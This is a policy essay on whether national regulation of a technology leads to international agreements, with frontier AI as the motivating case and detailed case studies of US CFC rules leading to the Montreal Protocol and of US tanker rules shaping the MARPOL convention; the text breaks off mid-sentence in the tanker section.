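# When national regulation comes before international agreement: earlier technologies and frontier AI

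## What it means for a national rule to lead to an international one

Governments often regulate a dangerous technology at home before they reach an international agreement on it. Sometimes a treaty follows, but states may also settle for an informal arrangement or nothing binding. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is early in this process, and the outcome is not yet known.

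Several jurisdictions already have domestic rules for frontier AI. A domestic rule is a binding law, regulation or funding condition that one state, or a part of one, applies within its jurisdiction. The European Union is a union of states, but its regulations apply within its borders much as national laws do. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes one such rule, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a body of the European Commission.

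No treaty limits frontier AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies how a cap on the computing power used in training might end, but it has to assume both the cap and its signatories because only proposals exist so far. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A week earlier, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) had urged international legal efforts to regulate the technology.

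The Council of Europe, a body of European states separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members, according to the European law journal eucrim. It does not impose the cap on frontier development that Finke has in mind.

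In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) argues that domestic AI laws are worth having even without an international limit, because much regulation deals with harm at home. Many people in the United States doubt this. They reason that regulation slows American companies but not Chinese ones, so the United States falls behind and the harms arrive anyway from elsewhere. Sunstein replies that nobody would suspend American fraud law or the Clean Air Act until China passed similar laws, and that an American AI commission that protected property and cybersecurity would be worth having for the same reason.

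That answer is right but incomplete. Matt Reardon, a reader, commented on the essay that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to guard against existential risk, and that those rules apply to exactly the work that countries are racing to do. Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) similarly distinguishes the use of AI systems at home, which governments can regulate and already do, from the development of ever more capable systems at the global frontier, where traditional regulation is much less effective. The prospect of an international agreement matters a great deal for rules on frontier development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives the usual reasons: the hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance probably takes several countries; AI harms cross borders; and states that compete without an agreement may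 neglect safety.

Sunstein also suggests in passing that domestic climate rules more plausibly spur other countries to act than reduce the chances of a deal, as people who would hold them back believe, but concedes that this claim would need a lot of justification. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts domestic regulation among four steps towards international control of frontier AI. He warns against expecting the others soon, since domestic regulation of nuclear power has grown piecemeal over some seventy years. Neither work shows that domestic rules lead to international ones. Earlier technologies offer some evidence on that question, provided the terms are clear.

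### What counts as an international rule

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists four tests: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must have the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. An agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. "Convention" and "protocol" are names for treaties, and a "declaration" may also be one. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not.

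A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific limits to later protocols. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, under which states adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. For tobacco, the American Society of International Law, in *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, lists advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability as subjects for protocols. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, call the method legally binding and incremental. It is attractive because states can sign when they agree on little more than that a problem exists. But the protocols may never follow, so a convention alone is poor evidence that any state has accepted a limit.

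An international regime is the set of shared rules and procedures by which states govern an issue, whether or not a treaty contains them. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines regimes more formally as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge" in a given area. A regime with no treaty is informal. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose 35 member states follow a common policy on missile exports and meet every year, but which by its own description "is not a treaty".

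Non-binding guidelines are agreed standards that states or institutions follow without a legal duty under international law. The MTCR's export guidelines are an example. They also show how guidelines differ from a regime, because a country outside the group can adopt them, as members encourage, without having a seat at meetings or a vote on changes.

An international arrangement that is non-binding on governments can still lead to binding rules for companies. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) owe each other no legal duty, but each government applies the guidelines through its own law, so a company that wants to export a listed rocket part needs a licence. That rule binds the company as much as any other. The governments themselves are under no such constraint. The MTCR has no regime-wide verification, and when a question arises, members consult each other in pairs.

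### Five routes from one to the other

A domestic rule might lead to any of these outcomes by at least five routes.

1. Regulated firms want their rivals bound too. Their competitive loss, meaning what they lose to rivals that are not regulated, gives companies that fought the rule at home a reason to lobby for the same rule abroad.
2. A large market makes its rule a condition of entry. Foreign firms that already have to meet this market access condition have less to lose from an international version, and their governments have less to defend.
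3. The rule serves as a template. Negotiators who need a text copy the wording or structure of one that some country already uses.
4. The threat of unilateral action, meaning regulation by one state without waiting for others, sets a deadline for negotiators. Governments that expect a powerful state to act alone on a known date may prefer a common rule that they helped to write.
5. The rule shows that compliance is affordable. Forecasts of ruin lose force once firms in one country have complied and stayed in business.

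The fullest study of the first of these is DeSombre's *Domestic sources of international environmental policy* (2000), which examines which major American rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries the United States tried to extend to other countries, and with what success. DeSombre argues that a domestic rule can turn environmentalists and industry from opponents into allies. Environmentalists want wider protection, industry wants its foreign competitors under the same burden, and together they often push for economic restrictions on countries that resist. DeSombre finds that power and threats play a significant part in the spread of such rules, even though the field has a reputation for friendly cooperation.

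The evidence is mainly American, so it applies best to countries whose markets others cannot easily do without. A small state can hardly set a deadline for other countries, but it can write a rule that serves as a good template or show that complying with a rule costs little.

Some of the routes can also work against a treaty. A treaty may seem unnecessary if foreign firms follow a large market's rule everywhere they sell. If compliance turns out to be ruinous, the example discourages other governments.

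### Sequence and cause

A national rule led to an international one if, without it, the international rule would not have existed or would have come later, been weaker or had different content. Showing that the national rule came first is not enough to establish this, because one rule can precede another without causing it.

Tobacco shows why it is hard to infer from dates alone that national rules led to an international one. The World Health Organization had worked on tobacco since 1970, largely by studying the health effects of smoking and supporting national control programmes, and governments adopted the framework convention in 2003. But according to a United Nations account of the convention's origins, the idea of using international law emerged only in the 1990s, because of globalisation, economic liberalisation and the power of the multinational tobacco companies. The national programmes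 may still have helped, for instance by showing ministries which measures worked. However, they had existed for two decades before the idea of a treaty took hold, so something else has to explain the timing.

A treaty often follows a trigger event, an accident or discovery that makes governments willing to negotiate. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If that is right, and a treaty follows an AI disaster in 2030, the national laws already in force would predate the treaty by years but might have had no influence on it. A scientific discovery can also prompt one government to legislate at once and a conference of governments to act later, in which case the law and the treaty share a cause and the law did not produce the treaty.

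A treaty may also record what states would have done anyway. Krasner describes a sceptical school that sees regimes as ineffectual at best. On that view, states sign limits they already meant to keep, and the early domestic rule is only the first sign of a policy that other states were reaching independently. The prospect of a treaty can even prompt the national rule, when a government that expects negotiations legislates early to strengthen its bargaining position.

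A domestic rule may have little effect on whether a treaty exists but a large effect on what it contains, so it helps to consider the two separately. When an accident prompts ministers to seek an agreement within months, their officials need a draft, and they may take its definitions and thresholds from an existing domestic rule.

Three kinds of evidence can show influence of one sort or the other. Copied text is the easiest to check. An odd definition or an arbitrary number that appears in both rules is hard to explain as coincidence, whereas a shared aim proves little, since any two rules on the same danger will have similar aims. Eunews reported that when the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that the AI Act "goes global". She was presenting the Act as a template, and as a politician she had an interest in doing so. Comparing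 the two texts would test her claim. Even a perfect match would show influence only on the wording, because the Council's members might have wanted a convention even if the Act had not existed.

Negotiators' records can also show why a government changed its position. Drafts, minutes and cables from the time are better evidence than memoirs, whose authors tend to remember their own country's law as decisive.

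Changes in industry positions are especially relevant to the lobbying route. A domestic rule's influence is suggested when a company opposed international limits, came under the rule, and then asked for international limits before any trigger event, such as an accident. If the company changed its position only after the accident, or after patenting a substitute for the regulated product, the accident or the patent could also explain the change.

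### The seven cases

Most comparisons between AI and older technologies start from institutions that exist. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars have drawn on the international bodies for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics, and on several arms control treaties. Finke's survey, which runs from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, is a sensible way to study his question of how treaties handle withdrawal. It can't show whether domestic rules lead to treaties, because it includes only agreements that states concluded.

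*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares technologies, including some, such as encryption and the Internet, whose governance does not resemble the nuclear model. Vermeer argues that the right precedent depends on what AI turns out to be like. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like nuclear governance may suit it. If it is dangerous and easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the closer precedent.

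In the seven cases that follow, chosen for their different endings, domestic action came before the international outcome. Three ended in treaties: American restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons (chemicals that damage the ozone layer), American safety and pollution rules for oil tankers, and national regulation of nuclear power plants. National controls on missile exports ended in the informal Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Safety guidelines for recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) spread from country to country without a treaty. The last two cases produced no binding international limits. National bans on human cloning came before a failed attempt at a worldwide treaty, and domestic climate policies exist alongside climate treaties that currently set no binding cap on each country's emissions.

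Because the seven cases were hand-picked, the three that ended in treaties do not imply that a domestic rule, on AI or anything else, has a 43 per cent chance of becoming one. Estimating that chance would require counting every domestic safety rule that no one tried to take abroad, and most of those left no diplomatic history to study. Well-documented cases also tend to be the dramatic ones. A single case can still show one of the five routes at work, in enough detail to check it against rival explanations, or show that countries can agree a treaty without some condition that people had thought essential.

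## Chlorofluorocarbon rules in the United States and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that do not burn, corrode metal or poison people. Manufacturers introduced them in the 1930s as a safer refrigerant and later used them in spray cans, plastic foams and car air conditioners, and as solvents for electronics. In 1978 the United States banned most of their use in spray cans. Nine years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited total CFC production. American government papers from the intervening years help show how much the ban influenced the treaty.

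In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere above the weather. Ozone there absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, but there is so little of it that at sea-level pressure it would form a film about three millimetres thick.

*Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989), a legal history, explains how CFCs destroy ozone. Most pollutants leave the lower atmosphere in about a week, chiefly through rain, but nothing there removes CFCs, which last for up to 120 years and slowly drift upwards. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom can destroy one ozone molecule after another because the reaction leaves it intact. CFCs therefore keep doing damage for decades after a country stops emitting them, and a country that stops gets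 little protection if others carry on.

### The aerosol bans

American consumers reacted before their government did. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, mainly in spray cans. Molina and Rowland held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and called for a boycott and a ban on cosmetic and convenience sprays. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and a trade magazine reportedly suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

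The campaign against them failed. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, Sunstein reports that Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Oregon banned sprays containing CFCs, and New York required a warning label. SC Johnson, followed by Gillette and other firms, broke with the rest of the industry and advertised sprays without CFCs. Almost every American company had switched before the federal ban, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

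In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall propose regulations" for any substance that might reasonably be expected to endanger health by affecting the ozone layer. The EPA did not have to prove that any harm had happened. Once it had judged a substance dangerous, the word "shall" arguably required it to regulate, which became important seven years later. The Act also called on the president to seek international agreements to protect the stratosphere.

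The aerosol ban rested on older statutes. The Food and Drug Administration banned CFC propellants in food, drugs and cosmetics, which had accounted for about 80 per cent of the CFCs in sprays, and the EPA banned them in most other products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Both rules took effect in late 1978 and exempted essential uses. CFC use in American aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent at little cost, although part of that fall came from the many companies that had switched before the ban. Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden also banned CFC propellants. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, agreed only to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent from 1976 levels and not to add production capacity.

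The bans showed that spray-can makers could do without CFCs cheaply. In Mexico, the industry led the switch itself because the alternatives cost so much less. The American ban also applied to imports, so European firms had to leave CFCs out of the sprays they sold in the United States. But neither the low cost of switching nor the import rule persuaded the larger European governments to follow. Andersen and colleagues point out that the European aerosol industry denied that alternatives were available even though European sprays on sale in America already used them. A firm that can easily make one version for export and another for its home market has little reason to want the stricter rule at home.

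The gains from the bans did not last. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main compounds, made up more than 80 per cent of world CFC production. Their combined output peaked in 1974 at over 700 million kilograms, then fell as people stopped buying CFC sprays. By 1986 it had almost returned to its peak because other uses had grown.

Political interest had faded in the meantime. In October 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering a freeze on emissions from the remaining uses. That year CFC manufacturers and companies that used CFCs founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against regulation. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November, and the EPA never finished the rule. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the ozone talks indicated that they would not have supported the aerosol ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. This gave other governments little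 reason to follow the American example.

### The deadlock of 1983–85

European producers had more to lose from an aerosol ban than American producers did. France, Italy and Britain made CFCs on a large scale and exported many of them, and after the American ban the European Community became the world's leading producer. The British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest manufacturers. Unlike the American public, the European public took little interest in the ozone layer.

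The American position changed in 1983, after William Ruckelshaus replaced Anne Gorsuch, an opponent of regulation, as head of the EPA. Mid-level EPA officials argued that the United States should support an international aerosol ban because it already had one at home. The United States joined Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland in what became known as the Toronto Group. Sunstein observes that the United States was asking for an agreement that would copy its existing rule, so other countries would bear the costs and Americans would share the benefits.

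The Community replied in late 1984 by proposing a ban on new production capacity, a version of its own domestic policy. According to Militello's *The Battle of Montreal* (2019), the Toronto Group rejected the ban because it would have let only countries with unused capacity increase production, making existing market shares permanent. The Group then proposed combining the aerosol cut with the capacity cap. This would have required new regulation from every party, and the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union rejected it.

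In January 1985, American negotiators cited a new theory from Harvard that ozone might suddenly collapse once chlorine in the atmosphere passed a certain threshold. European negotiators called this alarmist.

Two months later, 43 countries met in Vienna and finished a framework convention that set no limits. The parties promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take appropriate measures to protect the ozone layer. CFCs appeared only in an annex, among many substances that might affect the ozone layer. At the American delegation's request, the conference also asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), in a resolution, to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding protocol in 1987.

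The two domestic rules hindered an agreement. Each side proposed the rule it already had, which would add no costs at home, and resisted the other's, which would. A domestic rule is most useful as a template for an agreement when it is the only one, or when the countries with competing rules don't care much which is adopted. The talks began to progress again after American officials gave up on a worldwide aerosol ban in 1986 and instead proposed a limit on total emissions, under which market forces would determine which products stopped using CFCs first.

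### *NRDC v. Thomas*

By then an American court had put the EPA on a timetable. The agency had told Congress in 1983 that it had no immediate plans for further CFC rules, and the NRDC sued it in November 1984. In its 1980 notice, the EPA had called continued CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat to health and the environment. The NRDC argued that this was the judgement described in the 1977 amendment, and that the EPA therefore had a duty to regulate. The industry alliance joined the case as a defendant. The EPA and the NRDC agreed on a settlement in December 1985, and a federal judge approved it in May 1986.

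In a July 1986 memo, State Department lawyer Deborah Kennedy explained the order's terms to John Negroponte, who ran the department's work on oceans and the environment. The order let the EPA decide whether to regulate. The agency had to propose regulations by 1 May 1987, or propose to take no action and explain why, and then make a final decision by 1 November 1987. Kennedy wrote that the domestic process and the international talks could run independently or together, "but at some point it makes sense for them to come together."

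A year later, Colson and Kennedy (1987), in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, advised Negroponte on whether a decision to take no action would survive a legal challenge. Courts normally defer to the EPA and overturn a decision only if it is arbitrary and capricious. But the agency's own record now contained statements that continued CFC use carried a large risk of ozone depletion. The lawyers' best judgement was that a court would not uphold inaction. The government therefore expected to regulate CFCs at home whatever happened in the negotiations.

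Officials then postponed the domestic deadline, partly to suit the talks. Lee Thomas, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus at the EPA, explained the delay in draft Senate testimony of May 1987, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* file on stratospheric ozone. The EPA and the NRDC had jointly asked the court to allow until 1 December 1987 for a proposal and 1 August 1988 for a final rule. The EPA had not finished its studies, and it agreed with the State Department that publishing a domestic proposal before the negotiations ended, which was due to happen in September, could unsettle them. If the talks failed, Thomas wrote, the EPA would consider acting with like-minded countries or alone, and would look for measures that put the most pressure on others to follow.

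The officials involved recorded this at the time, which makes it good evidence that a domestic legal duty affected the negotiations. The pressure fell mainly on people in Washington. Several agencies opposed a strong treaty, and Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, wanted to wait for scientific consensus and near-universal participation. When the dispute reached Reagan in the summer of 1987, the State Department argued, among other things, that without a treaty the EPA would have to regulate alone. That made a treaty the better option for anyone worried about American competitiveness. Reagan sided with the State Department.

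The deadline gave European companies much less reason to agree. According to Militello, they expected that if the talks failed, the United States would have to tighten its own rules, which would improve Europe's competitive position. The prospect of the United States acting alone was therefore almost attractive to them. It threatened them only when combined with trade measures, and members of Congress were drafting restrictions on imports from countries that refused to share the burden.

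### Why American industry changed sides

Domestic limits alone did not lead American industry to ask for international ones. When the government began to support a worldwide aerosol ban in 1983, industry organisations objected vigorously, even though their members had been under the same ban at home for five years. They feared that accepting it would give weight to speculative science and lead to controls on other uses. Their opposition counts against the idea that regulated firms naturally want their rivals bound too. The American firms that made spray cans had lost little because they had found cheap substitutes, and CFC producers had much more to lose from further controls than they could gain from a worldwide aerosol ban.

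In 1986 the industry alliance endorsed an international agreement, and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, supported a worldwide freeze. Sunstein considers the reasons unclear but lists several possible ones. Producers had made progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and the publicity was bad. American firms also expected an advantage over foreign ones in the market for new products. DuPont warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries outside the agreement. European officials suspected that American producers had already secretly developed substitutes.

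The court-ordered timetable probably mattered as well, although there is less direct evidence for this. The alliance had been a party to the lawsuit since March 1985 and knew that the EPA would soon have to decide on further controls. Those controls could put its members at a competitive disadvantage unless foreign firms faced them too. The change of position also came after the discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, so its timing can't show which cause mattered most.

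Another piece of draft EPA testimony in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library explains why DuPont had more to gain from a treaty than from another American rule. The EPA had convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from the United States, Japan, Britain and West Germany to study substitutes. The panel concluded that the obstacle was economic rather than technical or environmental, because nobody would buy a more expensive chemical while the cheap one remained legal. It thought that only worldwide regulation would create a large enough market, and that companies could sell the substitutes within six years if the prices of existing CFCs rose enough.

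CFC-12, used in refrigerators and car air conditioners, cost about 70 cents a pound, and DuPont expected to sell its replacement, FC-134a, for $2 to $4. CFC-11, used in foam, cost 60 cents, and DuPont put the price of its replacement at $1.25 to $2.50. Car and refrigerator makers said they could accept a chemical several times more expensive because it was a small part of the cost of their equipment. Makers of rigid foam insulation were more worried. An American foam maker would have a serious grievance if it paid four times as much for a main ingredient while a foreign competitor paid the old price.

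DuPont had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to sell the substitutes. But the prices are a plausible reason for its change of mind, and they help to explain the size of the cuts that American negotiators wanted. The EPA preliminarily estimated that a 30 per cent reduction in CFC-11 and CFC-12 would cost around $700 million up to 2000, mostly for steps such as recycling and alternative packaging. Industry could therefore meet a modest limit without buying new chemicals. The EPA and the State Department argued within the government that a 20 per cent cut would be too weak for this reason, but that a further 30 per cent would push companies to develop substitutes.

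### What acting alone was worth

The economic case strongly favored controls. The EPA estimated what the United States would gain by making the Montreal Protocol's cuts alone, and what it would gain if the rest of the world joined in. Sunstein takes the figures from the economist Scott Barrett. Dollar amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars, and the ozone figures are projected losses.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
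|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The cost is $21 billion whether the United States acts alone or under the treaty, because American companies make the same cuts. The treaty adds $2,202 billion in benefits to the United States because other countries' cuts protect Americans too.

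There are reasons to doubt these numbers. They depend on projections of skin cancer and cataracts as far ahead as 2165, including more than five million American deaths from skin cancer without controls and about 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut. They also use a low discount rate, so a death in the distant future counts for nearly as much as one today. And the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 65, they would still cover the costs. The President's Council of Economic Advisers did its own analysis and also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which helped to settle the argument inside the administration.

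However, American cuts alone would only have delayed ozone loss. They would have prevented about a third of the projected loss by 2050 but made almost no difference by 2100, because rising emissions elsewhere would have overwhelmed them. Most of the $1,352 billion benefit therefore came from this delay.

Many international problems have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country does better if all cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Sunstein argues that ozone was different because the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, whereas prominent American analyses of the Kyoto climate treaty found that its costs to the country would exceed its benefits. That incentive to cut CFCs alone made an American promise to regulate believable. It also meant that other countries could benefit from American cuts without making their own, which is why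 the Montreal Protocol's trade terms mattered so much.

### The terms of 1987

The negotiators started far apart. In November 1986 the United States called for a freeze followed by reductions of up to 95 per cent, with regular reviews of the science. The European Community would at first accept little more than a freeze. The chairman of the April 1987 session proposed a freeze, a cut of 20 per cent and then a further 30 per cent, but governments had yet to agree on whether the last step should be automatic or require a vote. Despite doubters in the administration, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution demanding cuts of at least half.

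The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, required developed countries to cut their production and consumption of five CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. It also froze three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The limits applied to each group of chemicals as a whole, weighted by how much each chemical damages the ozone layer, so a country could cut whichever uses were cheapest to replace. The parties could add substances to the list by a two-thirds vote.

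Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the protocol. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later imports of products that contained them. A country that stayed out to attract CFC factories would therefore have had trouble selling what they made. Members also agreed to consider restrictions on products made with CFCs but not containing them, and to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members. In May 1987 American officials had found wide support for the ban on bulk imports but no consensus on products or technology, so the final terms went further than many governments had been ready to accept that spring.

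India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The Protocol therefore let developing countries increase their use up to a set ceiling for ten years before halving it over the next ten. American officials had worried that such concessions, if fully used, could double the permitted level of world production. A fund to pay for developing countries' transition followed in 1990.

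The trade limits had more force than one might expect from the number of early members. Andersen and colleagues note that almost all the countries with significant production or use of CFCs had signed. Many of the factories that used CFCs in developing countries belonged to multinational companies based in member countries or made goods for export to them, so they had a reason to switch away from CFCs even if their host governments did not join.

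### How much the American rules mattered

The 1978 American rules prohibited CFCs in one type of product, while the Protocol limited the total amount of each group of chemicals that a country made and used, so the EPA had to write new regulations to carry it out. Militello argues that the Protocol exported a level of protection that the United States already enforced. That was true of the aerosol ban the United States proposed in 1983, but not of the terms it signed in 1987.

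The 1986 baseline also gave the United States no credit for acting early. A country that still used CFCs in spray cans could make part of its cut by doing what the United States had done in 1978. The United States had already made that cheap reduction and had to make its cuts in refrigeration, foam and solvents. Governments that expect a treaty to measure cuts from a recent year have a reason not to act first.

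The American rules more plausibly affected whether and when a treaty came about. The obvious alternative explanation, the Antarctic ozone hole, cannot explain why governments were negotiating at all. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna resolution had set a target date of 1987, and the NRDC had sued the EPA before that resolution.

It is less certain whether the hole explains why the talks succeeded. Sunstein thinks it played a significant part in changing the politics, but Militello thinks historians have overestimated its influence. Thomas's draft testimony partly supports Militello's view, because the EPA's risk assessment and its decisions up to then assumed that the cause of the hole was still unknown. But voters and senators could have responded to the discovery even if officials left it out of their formal analysis. The hole probably made agreement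 easier. A major international scientific review in 1986 gave governments a firmer basis for agreement by predicting large ozone losses if CFC use kept growing.

The 1977 amendment seems to have mattered more than the aerosol ban. The ban gave the United States a reason to join the Toronto Group in 1983, but the group's proposal failed. The amendment supported the lawsuit that forced the EPA to make a further decision, and it gave the State Department one of its best arguments in 1987. The United States might still have backed a treaty without the lawsuit, given how much it stood to gain. The surviving memos show that officials took the deadline seriously, but they do not show that it changed the outcome. Much of the published account of the cabinet debate also comes from Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who had favoured a strong treaty.

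A more basic doubt is whether the Protocol itself changed what countries did. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler studied cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s and found that many countries had made them before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. They concluded that these early cuts were in the countries' own interest, which fits the sceptical view of treaties that Krasner describes.

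Ulrich Wagner disputed the emissions data behind this result in 2009, and Murdoch and Sandler published a reply. The disagreement is serious because Murdoch and Sandler's argument depends on how much each country cut and when. Even with perfect data, early cuts would be hard to interpret, because governments knew from 1985 that a protocol was likely, and companies that expected one had reason to start cutting before it bound them. Sunstein, who accepts much of Murdoch and Sandler's account, concedes that it is unclear how many of the early reductions would have happened without the prospect of a treaty.

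Timothy Swanson and Robin Mason, also economists, found that the Protocol had a real effect. They seem more likely to be right about the long run, even if Murdoch and Sandler are right about the first few years. Self-interest was strongest in rich countries with high rates of skin cancer and companies ready to sell substitutes, but the EPA's projections for 2100 show that the ozone layer depended on the other countries, including developing countries that had asked for delay and money in return for joining. The treaty also created the market for substitutes that the EPA's panel had found missing. ICI changed its mind after Montreal, when it saw the commercial opportunities in substitutes, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a complete end to CFCs.

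### The ozone layer since 1987

The parties repeatedly tightened the Protocol, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000. In 2009 the Protocol became the first treaty that every member of the United Nations had ratified. By 2017 countries had phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controlled.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly, as expected given how long CFCs stay in the atmosphere. The latest full UN scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO, the UN's meteorological agency. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

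The size of the Antarctic ozone hole varies greatly from year to year. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in more than two decades. In September 2026, however, the hole grew to 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade. The long-term recovery remains on track, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Pollution from ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products is a more lasting concern. According to new research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these emissions, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

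## American tanker rules and the international convention on ship pollution

Companies can fill spray cans differently for America and Europe, but the same oil tanker may unload in Texas one month and in Rotterdam the next. A country that imports a lot of oil can therefore influence tanker design worldwide by deciding which ships may enter its ports. The United States tried this twice, first by threatening in the 1970s to require costly equipment on every tanker that entered its ports, and then by passing a law in 1990 to shut out tankers with a single hull. Both times the main treaty on pollution from ships changed soon afterwards, though not always as American officials had wanted.

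Governments adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) in 1973 at the UN agency now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), where they still negotiate its amendments. The convention applies to 99 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to IMO's *Pollution Prevention* page.

### How tankers put oil into the sea

An unloaded tanker needs the weight of seawater, called ballast, to sail safely. Until the 1950s, crews pumped ballast into some of the empty cargo tanks and washed out the others with seawater. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo clung to the tank walls and mixed with this water. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) explains that captains pumped the mixture overboard before reaching port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. An average tanker lost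 about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report to Congress* (1978) estimated that tankers released about 1.35 million tons of oil a year worldwide. Tank cleaning and ballasting accounted for 80 per cent of this, and accidents for only 15 per cent.

Segregated ballast tanks reduce routine oil discharges because they have their own pipes and hold only water, so the ballast never touches oil. However, they take up space that could have held cargo. A double bottom is a second layer of steel beneath the cargo tanks, and a double hull continues that layer up the sides. Both reduce spills from accidents, since the inner layer may still hold the oil if a rock pierces the outer one. Segregated ballast tanks can provide some of this protection too if the builder puts them between the cargo and the sea.

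The earliest international rules regulated how crews operated tankers and did not require owners to install equipment. A 1954 treaty limited the oil content of discharges within 50 miles of a coast. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground and spilled 35 million gallons of oil off Britain and France, and two years later governments agreed that a tanker could discharge no more than one fifteen-thousandth of its capacity on a voyage. Shell, which hoped to head off equipment requirements, had developed a procedure called "load on top" that could meet this limit without new equipment. The crew collected the oily water in one tank, drained the water from beneath the oil, and loaded the next cargo on top of what remained. But the procedure worked only if crews followed it on the open sea, where there was little monitoring.

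### An American law with a deadline for other governments

In July 1972 Congress passed the Ports and Waterways Safety Act. It ordered the department in charge of the Coast Guard to draft minimum design standards for tankers, which would apply both to foreign ships in American waters and to American ships in foreign trade. The department had to send its drafts to international bodies for consideration as international standards. It could not bring them into force before 1 January 1974 unless they matched an international agreement. Without such an agreement, it had to bring in, by 1 January 1976, whichever of its own drafts it thought appropriate.

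Other governments therefore had about eighteen months before the United States could act alone, and three and a half years before it had to. Congress meant this deadline to put pressure on foreign governments, whereas the court deadline in the ozone case put pressure mainly on American officials.

The Act's design provisions name no particular equipment, but Mitchell (1994), in *Regime Design Matters*, reports that American proposals at the time included double hulls and segregated ballast for all large tankers. At the conference that adopted MARPOL in the autumn of 1973, the United States asked for segregated ballast and double bottoms. The large oil companies, most of them American, at first opposed segregated ballast but came to support it because they expected the United States to impose something worse on its own. Many shipping states also reluctantly supported segregated ballast, to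 avoid double bottoms.

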